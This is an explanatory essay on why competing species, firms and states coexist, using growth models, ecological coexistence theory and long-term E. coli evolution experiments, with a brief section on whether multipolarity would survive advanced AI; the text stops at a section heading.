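# Why many competing agents coexist in nature and society, and whether they would with advanced AI

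## What needs explaining when many agents share the same world?

Competitive coexistence occurs when several agents persist while drawing on the same limited resources. An agent here is anything that acts as a unit to pursue goals or reproduce, such as an organism, a firm, a state or an AI system. Ecologists study coexistence among species, economists among firms, and historians and scholars of international relations among states.

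Coexistence is puzzling because success usually brings resources, and resources make further success easier. A state that conquers a province gains taxes and recruits, which help it conquer the next one. A company with higher revenue can hire more people and build a better product. A tree that outgrows its neighbours takes their light. If nothing worked against this loop, whoever pulled ahead early would hold everything by now. Yet the world contains about 200 states and millions of firms and species, and most of the early leading states and firms are gone.

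### How a lead grows or shrinks

Whether an early lead matters depends on how growth responds to size. A simple equation separates the cases:

dx/dt = k·x^a

Here x is an agent's size, dx/dt is its speed of growth, k is its efficiency at turning resources into growth, and the exponent a determines how strongly growth depends on size. Doubling x multiplies the speed of growth by 2^a, so the speed doubles when a = 1, quadruples when a = 2, and rises by only about 41 per cent when a = 1/2. An exponent above 1 corresponds to what economists call increasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, credit the equation to Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, who used it to describe self-copying molecules before the origin of life.

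For a = 1 the solution is exponential growth, x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting size. For any other exponent it is x(t) = [x₀^(1−a) + (1−a)·k·t]^(1/(1−a)). If two agents have the same efficiency, k = 1, and start at 1.1 and 1.0, their sizes at t = 0.9 are as follows.

| Exponent | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.07 |
| a = 1 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.10 |
| a = 2 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

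With a = 1, the ratio stays at 1.1. With a = 1/2, it shrinks towards 1. By t = 100 the sizes are about 2,606 and 2,601, so the absolute gap is larger than at the start, but the two are nearly equal in relative terms. With a = 2, the leader's size becomes infinite at t = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, when the follower has reached only 11. Nothing real grows to infinity, so in practice the leader runs into some outside limit while its rival is still small.

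Efficiency matters as well as the head start. When a = 1, if two agents start at the same size and one grows at 3 per cent a year while the other grows at 2 per cent, the first will be about 22,000 times larger after a thousand years. Biologists call this survival of the fittest. When a is above 1, the result is "survival of the common", a phrase Karev and Koonin repeat, because a larger agent can beat a more efficient one. With a = 2, a newcomer twice as efficient as the incumbent but a third of its size still loses. When a is below 1, the result is "survival of everybody", and long-run shares settle in proportion to k^(1/(1−a)). Karev and Koonin show that this holds even when the total population is fixed, so that one agent can grow only if others shrink.

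Even if every agent survives, their sizes can be very unequal under that formula. An agent that is 10 per cent more efficient than its rival ends up 1.21 times as large when a = 1/2, 2.6 times as large when a = 0.9, and nearly 14,000 times as large when a = 0.99.

Luck does not explain lasting coexistence either. Suppose two agents have a = 1 and the same average efficiency, but each has good and bad years at random. The ratio of their sizes has no tendency to return to its starting point and tends to become more lopsided over time, though the leader may change. A lasting division of resources requires a disadvantage for the leader, or an advantage for the followers, that grows with the lead.

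An exponent below 1 would supply that, and some ecologists have argued for one. *Diversity begets stability* (*Science*, 2024) presents a model that combines competition between species with this sublinear growth. In the model, no species excludes another, and communities with more species are more stable. In *Unpacking sublinear growth*, Aguadé-Gorgorió, Lajaaiti and colleagues (2025) trace the survival of all these species to an unrealistic feature of the mathematics. Growth per individual is k·x^(a−1), which becomes infinite as x approaches zero, so a species recovers even after competition has reduced it to a thousandth of an individual. When they kept an exponent of 3/4 but counted a species as extinct once it fell below two individuals, competition eliminated species again, and the risk of extinction rose with the initial number of species. Among the species that survived, greater diversity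 still brought greater stability.

It is also unclear how many living populations grow this way. Exponents near 3/4 appear repeatedly in data on metabolism and growth, but the review *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (2026) leaves open whether the resemblance between organisms and whole populations is a coincidence that researchers found partly because they were looking for it in noisy data.

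The best evidence for such growth comes from chemistry. Short strands of genetic material can copy themselves in the laboratory, but two strands of the same type tend to stick together, and a stuck pair cannot copy, so a type obstructs itself more as it becomes more common. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) models these reactions directly instead of assuming a growth curve. In the model, rare strands seldom meet their own kind, so they grow exponentially at a finite rate, and some types do die out. When a single type whose free strands do not pair up was added, it took up every further increase in the total concentration, even when it copied more slowly than its competitors. In a changeable environment, the others could then disappear by chance. Self-limiting growth in nearly all competitors can therefore fail to prevent one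 of them from taking over.

### Existing, persisting and keeping a balance

"Many agents coexist" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that many agents exist now. Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, warn ecologists not to infer coexistence from which species are present at one moment. A species may be present in a habitat only because migrants keep arriving from elsewhere, or it may be dying out. A count of states can mislead in the same way. Italy had several independent powers in 300 BC, but over the following decades Rome defeated a coalition of Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls, and then Pyrrhus, the king whom the Greek powers had invited in to fight it. According to the history essay *Collections* (2023), this gave Rome undisputed hegemony in Italy, meaning that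 it could dominate all the other states there.

Persistence is a stronger claim, and it has to specify a time span. Johnson and Hastings note that ecologists would mostly accept "co-occurring for a long time" as a definition of coexistence, but that what counts as long is somewhat arbitrary. For example, a century covers many generations of firms but is a short time for a tree species.

Agents can persist without returning to their old shares after a disturbance. In the equation with a = 1, a shock that halves the follower changes the ratio from 1.1 to 2.2, and the ratio stays there even though both agents persist. With a below 1, the ratio moves back. Ecologists call a community locally stable if it recovers from small shocks, and globally stable, or permanent, if its species tend to recover from large shocks and from any starting point at which all of them are present. Johnson and Hastings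 consider local stability too weak a standard for coexistence and global stability too strong. Stability also does not imply many agents, since, as Aguadé-Gorgorió and colleagues point out, a community with a single surviving species can be stable.

Finally, agents may maintain a balance on purpose, unlike the strands in the chemical model, which have no aims and whose shares settle through the reactions alone. States that ally against the strongest among them have to notice the threat, agree on a response and make the sacrifices it requires. Rome's opponents in Italy did all of this and lost, so deliberate balancing does not guarantee that the balance will hold.

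### The invasion test

Ecologists distinguish competitors that will persist from those that are only present for now by asking whether they can recover after becoming rare. Bad years reduce every population sooner or later, and one that cannot grow back from low numbers will eventually disappear.

The invasion growth rate is the long-term average growth per individual of a rare species once the other species have settled into their usual pattern without it. The condition for two competitors to coexist is that each has a positive invasion growth rate when the other is established, which *Permanence via invasion graphs* (2022) calls mutual invasibility.

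Suppose, in the growth equation, that an incumbent holds 99 per cent of a fixed total and a newcomer holds 1 per cent. With a = 1/2, an equally efficient newcomer grows about ten times as fast as the incumbent per unit of size and gains share quickly. With a = 1, equally efficient agents grow at the same rate per unit of size, so the newcomer gains share only if it is more efficient. With a = 2, the newcomer must be more than 99 times as efficient to gain share.

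The test is known to fail in some cases. A species that needs company to find mates or defend itself may persist for a long time at normal numbers but be unable to recover once it becomes rare, which ecologists call an Allee effect. In other models, a newcomer succeeds at first, but then the established species shift into a different state and the newcomer dies out. Johnson and Hastings therefore treat mutual invasibility as neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence in general. The test works well for two competitors whose growth slows as their numbers rise.

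Coexistence is harder to test for with three or more competitors, because removing one may cause others to collapse. In a cycle like the game of rock, paper, scissors, where each species beats one rival and loses to the other, removing rock lets scissors eliminate paper, so no two-species community remains for rock to re-enter. The mathematician Josef Hofbauer devised a stricter criterion in 1981. It gives each species a fixed positive weight and adds up the weighted invasion growth rates for each possible community missing at least one species. If a single choice of weights makes all these sums positive, all the species persist.

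The surroundings must also settle down for an invasion growth rate to have a definite value. Lakes are warming, but plankton reproduce so fast that ecologists can ignore the trend when they study an invasion that takes a year or two. Researchers often can't ignore such trends when they study firms and states. A new firm with 1 per cent of a market may be able to grow under present conditions, but technology may change those conditions before it does.

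### Which unit to count

Any answer also depends on what counts as one agent. We can accurately describe a human body as one agent that controls all the resources inside its skin, or as trillions of cells living side by side. Similarly, a large company may be one competitor in its market and, seen from inside, hundreds of departments that compete for budget.

The choice of unit matters for the term "singleton", which writers on AI use most often for the end of competition. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so might a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine.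 Bostrom stresses that a singleton may contain many different independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does. It may even lack a central government, if everyone holds the same values or enforces the same moral code closely enough to act together.

A singleton can thus exist in a world full of competing firms and people. A million running copies of one AI model might be one agent or a million, depending on whether they pursue a common goal or each serve a different user.

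A world is multipolar when it contains several agents of similar power, and unipolar when it contains one agent that the others cannot resist. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control if it chooses. According to the entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, whether a lead is large enough depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage creates a singleton only if it uses that advantage.

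### The question for AI

To judge whether many agents would coexist with advanced AI, we need to know what conditions let agents of different sizes and abilities compete stably, and whether those conditions would last once AI systems do most of the competing. There are reasons to doubt that they would. Human organisations become harder to coordinate as they grow, and their members pursue their own interests. AI systems that share the same aims and exchange information far faster than people can might avoid many of these problems while keeping the advantages of size. AI systems that improve themselves could also push the exponent in the growth equation above 1. However, knowledge leaks to competitors, and rivals may combine against a leader whose advantage is growing.

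People disagree about how much we can learn from the past about whether competing agents would coexist with advanced AI. Plankton species and European states have long coexisted as competitors, which suggests that such coexistence is sturdier than theorists of AI sometimes assume. One objection is that these cases are weak evidence about where AI will end up, because none of the competitors came near the limits of what technology allows. Many balances in history also lasted until something overturned them, often suddenly. The historical record is also mixed. Bostrom sees in it a long trend towards larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He extrapolates this trend to a singleton, which he considers more likely than not.

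We can work out the condition under which each mechanism operates and then ask whether AI meets it. This is more useful than counting precedents, which can't settle the question because plankton and AI companies differ in almost every respect. The copying strands coexist because each type hinders its own growth more than it hinders the growth of other types. That condition doesn't depend on chemistry, so we can look for it among AI developers, for example by asking whether a company's expansion raises its own costs faster than its rivals' costs. We also have to check every serious competitor, because a single exception changed the outcome in the model by Kovács and colleagues. This approach may miss a mechanism that only AI makes possible, whether it favours one winner or many, because the list of conditions comes from nature and history.

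## Why does one species not take over an ecosystem?

Ecologists started from the principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that when two species compete for the same limiting resource, the one that uses it better eliminates the other. This principle predicts far fewer species than nature contains. Many biologists call it Gause's law, after the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause, who studied competitive exclusion in laboratory cultures in the 1930s.

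Suppose several species compete for a single resource. Each population grows when the resource is plentiful and shrinks when it is scarce, so at some concentration in between, which ecologists call R*, its births balance its deaths. A growing population uses up the resource until the concentration falls to its own R*, and any competitor with a higher R* then starves. Two species can therefore hold steady on one resource only if their R* values happen to be identical. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024) describes the general proof, which dates from the 1960s.

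In *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation*, Burson, Stomp and colleagues (2019) observed one kind of North Sea plankton displace another. When nitrogen was scarce, the bacterium *Cyanobium* reduced it to 4.85 micromoles per litre, and the alga *Nannochloropsis* reduced it to 5.43. When the alga started with 50 times the bacterium's volume, it dominated for more than a month but still died out, because the bacterium could live on less nitrogen. This happened even though the alga produced much more biomass from each unit of nitrogen.

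The principle seems to fail in open water. Phytoplankton are microscopic drifting organisms that live on light and dissolved nutrients, and most of them need the same few nutrients. Turbulence mixes the water, so they can't divide it into territories, and in summer the nutrients run so low that competition must be severe. Yet dozens of species live together in a small volume, where the principle predicts that one would exclude the rest. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, the ecologist Hutchinson (1961) explained this mainly by timing. If exclusion takes much less time than a change of season, the best competitor wins before conditions shift. If it takes much longer, the competitors experience the full range of conditions, and one can again exclude the rest. Plankton reproduce in days or weeks, so exclusion takes an intermediate amount of time, and the season may change to favor another species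 before the leading one has won.

Hutchinson saw that if shifting conditions were all that kept the species going, some of them should die out by chance. But fossils in the mud of Linsley Pond, in Connecticut, show the same few dominant algae living together for centuries or millennia. Shifting conditions don't explain this persistence unless something also helps a species recover when it becomes rare.

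### The rule for two competitors

The standard model of competition, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, shows what that help has to achieve:

(1/N₁)·dN₁/dt = r₁·(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

(1/N₂)·dN₂/dt = r₂·(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the densities of the two species, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates per individual without crowding. The coefficient α₁₁ measures how strongly species 1 slows its own growth, and α₁₂ measures how strongly species 2 slows the growth of species 1.

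The invasion test shows that two species coexist only if each limits itself more than it limits the other. Species 2 on its own grows until α₂₂N₂ = 1, which is a density of 1/α₂₂. If a few individuals of species 1 then arrive, their population grows at a per-capita rate of r₁·(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂), which is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. By the same reasoning, species 2 can invade species 1 only if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. If just one of these inequalities holds, one species excludes the other from any starting point. If both fail, whichever species is established first keeps the other out.

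Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, splits this rule into two quantities. One is niche overlap, where a niche is the set of resources and conditions that a species lives on:

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁/(α₁₁α₂₂))

The other is the ratio of the species' average fitnesses:

κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂/(α₁₁α₁₂))

Fitness here means the competitive ability of a whole species in a particular place. For animals that share food, Chesson calculates κ as the most a species could harvest, minus what it needs to maintain itself, divided by its sensitivity to changes in the food supply. Multiplying the two expressions gives α₂₁/α₁₁ = ρ·κ₁/κ₂, and dividing them gives α₁₂/α₂₂ = ρ·κ₂/κ₁. Both must be below 1, so the species coexist when

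ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

With ρ = 0.8, the fitness ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. In the table, α₁₁ and α₂₂ are 1, so each species alone would reach a density of 1.

| Advantage of species 1 | Growth of species 2 when rare, as a share of r₂ | Final density of species 1 | Final density of species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20% | +4% | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 30% | −4% | 1.00 | 0 |

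A 20 per cent advantage leaves the weaker species alive but outnumbered by about eight to one, while a 30 per cent advantage eliminates it. When the species overlap less, they can coexist despite larger differences in fitness. At ρ = 0.5, species 1 could be almost twice as fit as its rival without excluding it. At ρ = 1, any advantage leads to exclusion.

Ecologists call a mechanism equalising if it brings the fitness ratio closer to 1, and stabilising if it makes each species limit its own growth more strongly relative to its rivals' growth, which lowers ρ. For example, a predator that kills mainly the stronger competitor might cut that competitor's advantage from 30 to 20 per cent, which would be enough for coexistence at ρ = 0.8. Where overlap is complete, however, equalising mechanisms only slow exclusion, because they do not help a species recover from low numbers.

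Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, warn against assuming that the two effects vary independently, because almost any real change, such as faster uptake of one nutrient, alters both. They also caution that the inequality with ρ and κ applies only to two species and to a narrow family of models.

### How rarity becomes an advantage

Stabilising mechanisms work in different ways to produce negative frequency dependence, meaning that a type does better when it is rare and worse when it is common.

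Species that divide up resources leave each other's main food partly unused. Suppose one alga takes up nitrogen better and another takes up phosphorus better, and each mainly uses the nutrient that most limits its growth. When the phosphorus specialist becomes rare, phosphorus accumulates, and the few phosphorus specialists left grow quickly. As they multiply, they use up the surplus and their growth slows.

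This works only if trade-offs prevent any species from being best at everything. A cell has a limited amount of protein, for instance, and the protein it uses to take up one nutrient can't be used to take up another. Species can also create resources for each other. Hutchinson thought it nearly certain that some efficient algae need vitamins that less efficient algae release. If an efficient species crowded out the algae that supply its vitamins, it would run short of them and decline.

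The evidence for the theory of resource competition is fairly strong. *Coexistence research requires more interdisciplinary communication* (Hawlena, 2022) compares two reviews of experiments that tested the theory's predictions, including that the species with the lowest R* wins. One review counted 8 supporting studies out of 13. The other found 43 studies that the first had missed, and 41 of them supported the theory.

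Predators and diseases can produce the same advantage. A virus that infects only one kind of bacterium spreads easily while its host is common, because each new virus particle soon meets another host. As it spreads, the host population falls. Once hosts are scarce, most virus particles decay before they find one, so the infection fades and the surviving bacteria can multiply. Microbiologists call this "killing the winner". Generalist predators can have a similar effect if they concentrate on whatever prey is most abundant.

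Insects and fungi that specialise in one tree species gather where that species is common and kill its seedlings. *Is Variation in Conspecific Negative Density Dependence Driving Tree Diversity Patterns*, by Hülsmann, Chisholm and Hartig, reports evidence that trees of many species, at all latitudes, suffer from crowding by their own kind. The mere presence of this effect therefore can't explain why tropical forests hold so many more tree species than temperate ones.

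Enemies don't always protect diversity. If two prey species share a predator, an increase in one supports more predators, which then eat more of the other. Ecologists call this apparent competition because the prey harm each other as if competing for food. Chesson includes it in ρ, his measure of niche overlap, so species can overlap by sharing enemies as well as food. Where predation matters more than food, differences in diet do little to help species coexist.

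Changing weather can also favour rare species, but only under particular conditions. Suppose two tree species fill a forest. A tenth of the trees die each year, and seedlings fill the gaps in proportion to each species' seeds. In odd years a tree of species A makes three seeds for every one from a tree of species B, and in even years the ratio is reversed. When A is rare, nearly all the competing seeds come from B. A's population is therefore multiplied by 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 in its good years and by 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.93, in its bad years. Over two years A grows by 12 per cent.

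B gets no such benefit while it is common, because in its good years its extra seeds compete mainly with each other. The trees must also be long-lived. If every tree died each year, A would triple in a good year and shrink to a third in a bad one, gaining nothing overall. Ecologists call this the storage effect, because long-lived adults or dormant seeds carry the gains of good years through the bad ones. The University of Arizona's *The Storage Effect* lists three requirements: different responses to the environment, stronger competition in good years for common species than for rare ones, and a life stage that survives bad conditions.

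Change alone doesn't preserve species, since one of them may still do best on average. The storage effect supplies the mechanism missing from Hutchinson's timing argument. Chesson argues that variation works by giving species more ways to differ, and he considers it a common mistake to think that it works by interrupting competition. Kang and colleagues cite three decades of records from a Kansas prairie, where year-to-year variation in climate raised the growth of three dominant grasses when they were rare. Hawlena cautions that experiments on the storage effect seldom test both the shift in competition and the buffering that the theory requires.

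### Competition in a circle

Species can also coexist when each one beats one competitor and loses to another, as in rock, paper, scissors. Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* compete in this way. One strain makes a toxin that kills a sensitive strain but not a resistant one. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant strain, because the mutations that block the toxin also impair the uptake of nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin maker, because producing the toxin slows the toxin maker's growth.

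In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew all three strains together in three environments. In shaken flasks, every cell could meet every other. On plates, the bacteria stayed in patches. Each day the researchers pressed the plate onto velvet, then pressed a fresh plate onto the velvet to transfer the bacteria in the same pattern. In the third environment, also on plates, the researchers pressed each plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the patches.

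All three strains remained abundant on the undisturbed plates for the whole week, or about 66 generations. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, only the resistant strain remained detectable. The scrambled plates differed from the undisturbed ones only in the mixing, so the growth surface can't explain the difference.

In a mixed population, the toxin soon kills all the sensitive cells. No remaining strain can outgrow the resistant one, so it displaces the toxin maker. When the strains live in separate patches, the toxin kills only along the borders. At different borders, toxin makers advance into sensitive patches, resistant cells advance into toxin makers' patches, and sensitive cells advance into resistant patches. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, adds that toxin makers struggle in mixed water when they are rare, because they use resources to make the toxin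 while other strains share the space it clears.

The experiment is good evidence that a cycle of winners and losers needs local interaction to last, at least in this system. It is weaker evidence about long-term coexistence. Kerr and colleagues stopped after a week because sensitive cells were evolving resistance, which would have changed the competition between the strains. Many organisms also move more than bacteria on a plate, and *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) suggests that movement can either help or harm coexistence. Barabás and colleagues point out that even without evolution or movement, a cycle can swing more and more widely until one species dies out, although each species can grow when it is rare.

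### How many species can coexist

The argument about R* extends to any number of species. A limiting factor is anything that affects population growth and that the populations affect in turn, such as a nutrient, a predator or a supply of nesting holes. At a steady state, every species must have a growth rate of zero. With ten species, that gives ten equations. If there are only three limiting factors, only three quantities can adjust to satisfy the equations, so there is no solution except by coincidence. The number of species at a stable equilibrium therefore can't exceed the number of limiting factors, though it can be smaller.

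Some apparent exceptions come from counting too few factors. A culture that receives a single sugar contains several foods if some bacteria eat the waste that others release, so many species may live in it. Light can also count as more than one resource. Burson and colleagues repeated their experiment with phosphorus in short supply instead of nitrogen. The two species had almost identical R* values for phosphorus, 0.23 and 0.22 micromoles per litre, so in theory neither had an advantage. They coexisted stably whichever species began with 50 times the volume of the other. This is probably because the bacterium absorbs orange light well and the alga makes better use of red and blue, but the researchers did not vary the colour of the light to check.

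Other communities exceed the limit because they never reach a steady state or are not uniform across space. If the amount of food fluctuates, one species may depend on the average supply and another on occasional surges. Barabás and colleagues describe the second species as consuming the variance of the resource, which then acts as an additional limiting factor. Species can also generate the fluctuations themselves. In models from 1999, many species persisted on a few resources because their numbers kept rising and falling in irregular cycles. Kang and colleagues cite a plankton community from the Baltic Sea that showed chaotic behaviour over six years. Variation across space also raises the limit. Three habitats with two resources each can hold three species if a different species wins in each habitat.

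Hutchinson suggested that many lake plankton may have separate niches on the lake bed and along the shore, from which they drift into open water for part of the year. This would largely resolve the paradox in lakes, but not in the open ocean.

### Could the species simply be equal?

Neutral theory explains diversity without any advantage for rare species. It assumes that an individual's chances of surviving and reproducing don't depend on its species. In Chesson's terms, all species have the same κ, and ρ is 1 for every pair. The size of each species' population drifts at random, some species die out, and new ones arise or arrive from elsewhere. Stephen Hubbell, who developed the theory for forests, used it to reproduce the observed proportions of common and rare tree species with very few assumptions.

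Drift alone can be extremely slow to eliminate a species. Hutchinson considered a species so sparse that a biologist would hardly notice it, with one cell per litre in the top metre of a lake of one square kilometre, or a billion cells in total. If births and deaths were equally likely, its chance of disappearing would reach only 1 per cent after about 220 million generations. Perfectly equal species could therefore coexist for as long as most lakes exist.

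Neutral theory's weak point is its assumption that species are perfectly equal. In the same lake, a type with an advantage of 1 per cent per generation could grow from one cell in a billion to half the population in about 2,100 generations, if it survived the risky early ones. Purves and Turnbull (2010) argue in *Different but equal* that real species can't meet this standard of equality. Plants in one community often differ tenfold or more in traits such as seed size and growth rate, so the theory needs trade-offs that cancel these differences exactly. A tree that makes 10 seeds a year for 100 years has the same lifetime output as one that makes 100 seeds a year for 10 years, but living 36 days longer would give the second tree an advantage of about 1 per cent. Variation in weather or soil would also upset the balance.

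Experimental results are mixed. Burson and colleagues mention a 1980 study in which two bacteria with similar R* values for one nutrient coexisted as neutral theory predicts. Their own two plankton species also looked equal when they measured only phosphorus, but the populations returned to the same balance from opposite starting points instead of drifting. They ran each experiment once, though the tests with the full plankton community and with the isolated pair agreed. Together with the argument about small advantages, the plankton results make neutrality an unlikely explanation for whole communities. It may still describe groups of very similar species within them, as Purves and Turnbull accept.

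### When an invader eliminates the residents

Biological invasions test the theory because they introduce a species to rivals and prey that have not evolved alongside it. *Species coexistence in a changing world* (Valladares, Bastias and colleagues, 2015) reports that most introduced species fail to establish themselves. Those that succeed tend to compete strongly for a given supply of resources. In Chesson's terms, an invader may arrive with a high κ, for example because it has left its diseases and predators behind. Pollution or habitat damage may also help it by lowering the κ of native species. If its advantage exceeds 1/ρ, it eliminates them.

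Two of the best-known invaders eliminated residents by eating them. People released the Nile perch, a predator that can reach almost two metres, into Lake Victoria in the 1950s. Its numbers rose rapidly in the 1980s, and perhaps 200 of the lake's 500 or so species of cichlid fish disappeared. The cichlids had specialised in different foods. Some scraped algae from rocks, some crushed snails and others ate plankton. These differences reduced competition for food but gave little protection against a shared predator that could eat nearly all of them. The perch survived the collapse of its prey by eating shrimp, other small fish and its own young, so it continued to eat cichlids even after they became rare. Pollution made the water cloudier and poorer in oxygen over the same period, and biologists disagree about how much of the loss it caused. Some cichlids recovered after heavy fishing reduced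 the number of perch.

The brown tree snake reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. By the late 1980s it had eliminated most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without a predator that climbs trees at night. If the snake had eaten only birds, its numbers would have fallen as they became scarce, and the last birds might have had time to recover. But it also ate Guam's small lizards, which were plentiful and breed fast enough to withstand heavy predation. The lizards kept the snakes numerous, so predation on the birds did not ease as they became rare. This was apparent competition between lizards and birds, which the birds lost because they reproduce more slowly.

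Neither invader became the only species in its ecosystem. The perch still needs shrimp and small fish to eat, and the snake still needs lizards, so neither could survive if it eliminated all its prey.

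## Do identical competitors in a uniform environment stay identical?

The species in most ecological studies were already different when they met. Experimental evolution removes those differences by starting a population from copies of one cell. Researchers keep its surroundings as constant as they can and look for new types over thousands of generations. If all the cells compete for one food in a well-stirred liquid, competitive exclusion predicts a series of takeovers, called selective sweeps, in which the descendants of each better mutant replace all the other cells.

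The longest test of this prediction is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. The founding cells were identical except for harmless genetic markers. Each population lives in 10 millilitres of shaken liquid in which glucose was at first the only usable food. Every day, the researchers move 1 per cent of the liquid into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold over roughly 6.7 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against their descendants. Lenski reports in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that the populations have passed 75,000 generations.

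### How two types divide the day

By about generation 6,000, one population had split into two types, which researchers named L and S because they form large and small colonies on agar plates. L grows about 20 per cent faster on glucose, but as it grows it releases acetate, which is also a food. When the glucose runs out, both types stop growing while they adjust their metabolism to acetate, and S resumes first. L's share of the population therefore rises early in the day, and S's recovers later. Biologists call it cross-feeding when one type lives on what another releases.

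Neither type can eliminate the other, because whichever is common leaves more of the other's food, which lets the rare type recover. When L is common, it produces a lot of acetate, and the few S cells have little competition for it. When S is common, there is less acetate, so more of the day's growth depends on glucose, on which L grows faster.

This doesn't explain why no single type has evolved to do both jobs well. Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, attribute this to two limits on cell chemistry:

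acetate release ≥ α·(λ − λ₀), when λ is above λ₀

pause before growth on acetate ≥ β/(λ_C − λ)

λ is the growth rate on glucose, and the other symbols are constants that researchers measured in a different strain of *E. coli*. The first limit arises because fermentation, which produces acetate, needs less protein per unit of energy than respiration does, so fermenting frees protein for faster growth. The second arises because cells must run part of their sugar-processing chemistry backwards to live on acetate, and fast growers take longer to reverse it. At the critical rate λ_C the pause becomes infinite. Under these two limits, a fast grower must excrete acetate and be slow to start using it.

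In simulations with these limits, two strains often coexisted, but adding a distinct third strain always eliminated one of the three. Mukherjee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of evolution from random starting points, and the simulations converged on the same pair of growth rates. They also mixed real L and S cells in ratios of 10:1, 1:1 and 1:10, and every mixture settled into stable coexistence within days. When they added acetate every day, S no longer needed L to produce it, and L disappeared. L also disappeared when they replaced glucose with glycerol, on which the cells release no acetate.

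The food experiments are good evidence that this pair depends on the by-product. The simulations are weaker evidence about the distant future, because they assume that evolution can't break either limit. It hasn't so far, and L and S have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* (Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that suggest the split was not due to chance. When researchers removed one type, the other evolved a replacement with similar growth habits, even in samples taken 30,000 generations apart.

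Shaking made the liquid the same everywhere in the flask, but conditions still changed over time because each transfer began a new cycle of plenty and scarcity. Rocabert, Knibbe and colleagues (2017), in *Beware batch culture*, simulated evolution both with daily transfers and with a continuous flow of food. Cross-feeding appeared in both. It lasted with the transfers, but under continuous flow a fitter mutant eventually took over. Real bacteria in continuous cultures have kept up cross-feeding for hundreds of generations, though this may be too short for such a mutant to appear.

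Diversity evolves much faster when researchers provide the second food themselves. In *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli* (2010), Saxer, Doebeli and Travisano supplied twelve populations with both glucose and acetate, and all twelve contained a variety of colony sizes within about 330 generations. *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* (Herron and Doebeli, 2013) traced the order in which mutations spread in three populations on the same two foods. Mutations associated with faster growth on glucose spread first and exceeded 65 per cent by generation 342. Mutations associated with a quick switch to acetate began to spread only around then, probably because the glucose specialists left more acetate for other types to use.

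### Nine populations out of twelve

To find out whether L and S were an exception, Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from all twelve populations at 500-generation intervals. If two lineages coexist, a mutation can sweep through one and then stop, because the other never acquires it.

Nine of the twelve populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, according to a summary of this work in *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023). A later reanalysis, *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, gives a more cautious figure of over 10,000 generations in some populations. Two lineages can also coexist for a while because each keeps gaining useful mutations, but according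 to the reanalysis, this is unlikely to explain such long coexistence. Ecological differences probably sustain it, although Huang and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how most of these lineages live.

Selective sweeps continued inside the lineages. A new mutant's descendants could replace the rest of their own lineage while the neighbouring lineage survived. The division between two ways of living lasted, although most of the family lines within each one died out.

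Since each population began as copies, these results show that competitors don't need different starting abilities to end up in different niches. But perfect copies might not diverge, because errors in copying DNA supplied all the variation here, and each population has produced billions of mutations. The bacteria also reproduce without exchanging genes, so L can't acquire an improvement that arises in S. Copies that shared their improvements might stay alike for much longer.

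*Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* describes *E. coli* introduced into mouse guts. In some mice, the newcomers split into types that lasted more than 6,000 generations. In others, they went through repeated sweeps and picked up genes from other bacteria. But the mice with sweeps also had a resident strain of *E. coli*, which may have occupied the niches the newcomers would otherwise have evolved to fill, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing genes on whether the newcomers split.

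### When an advantage shrinks with success

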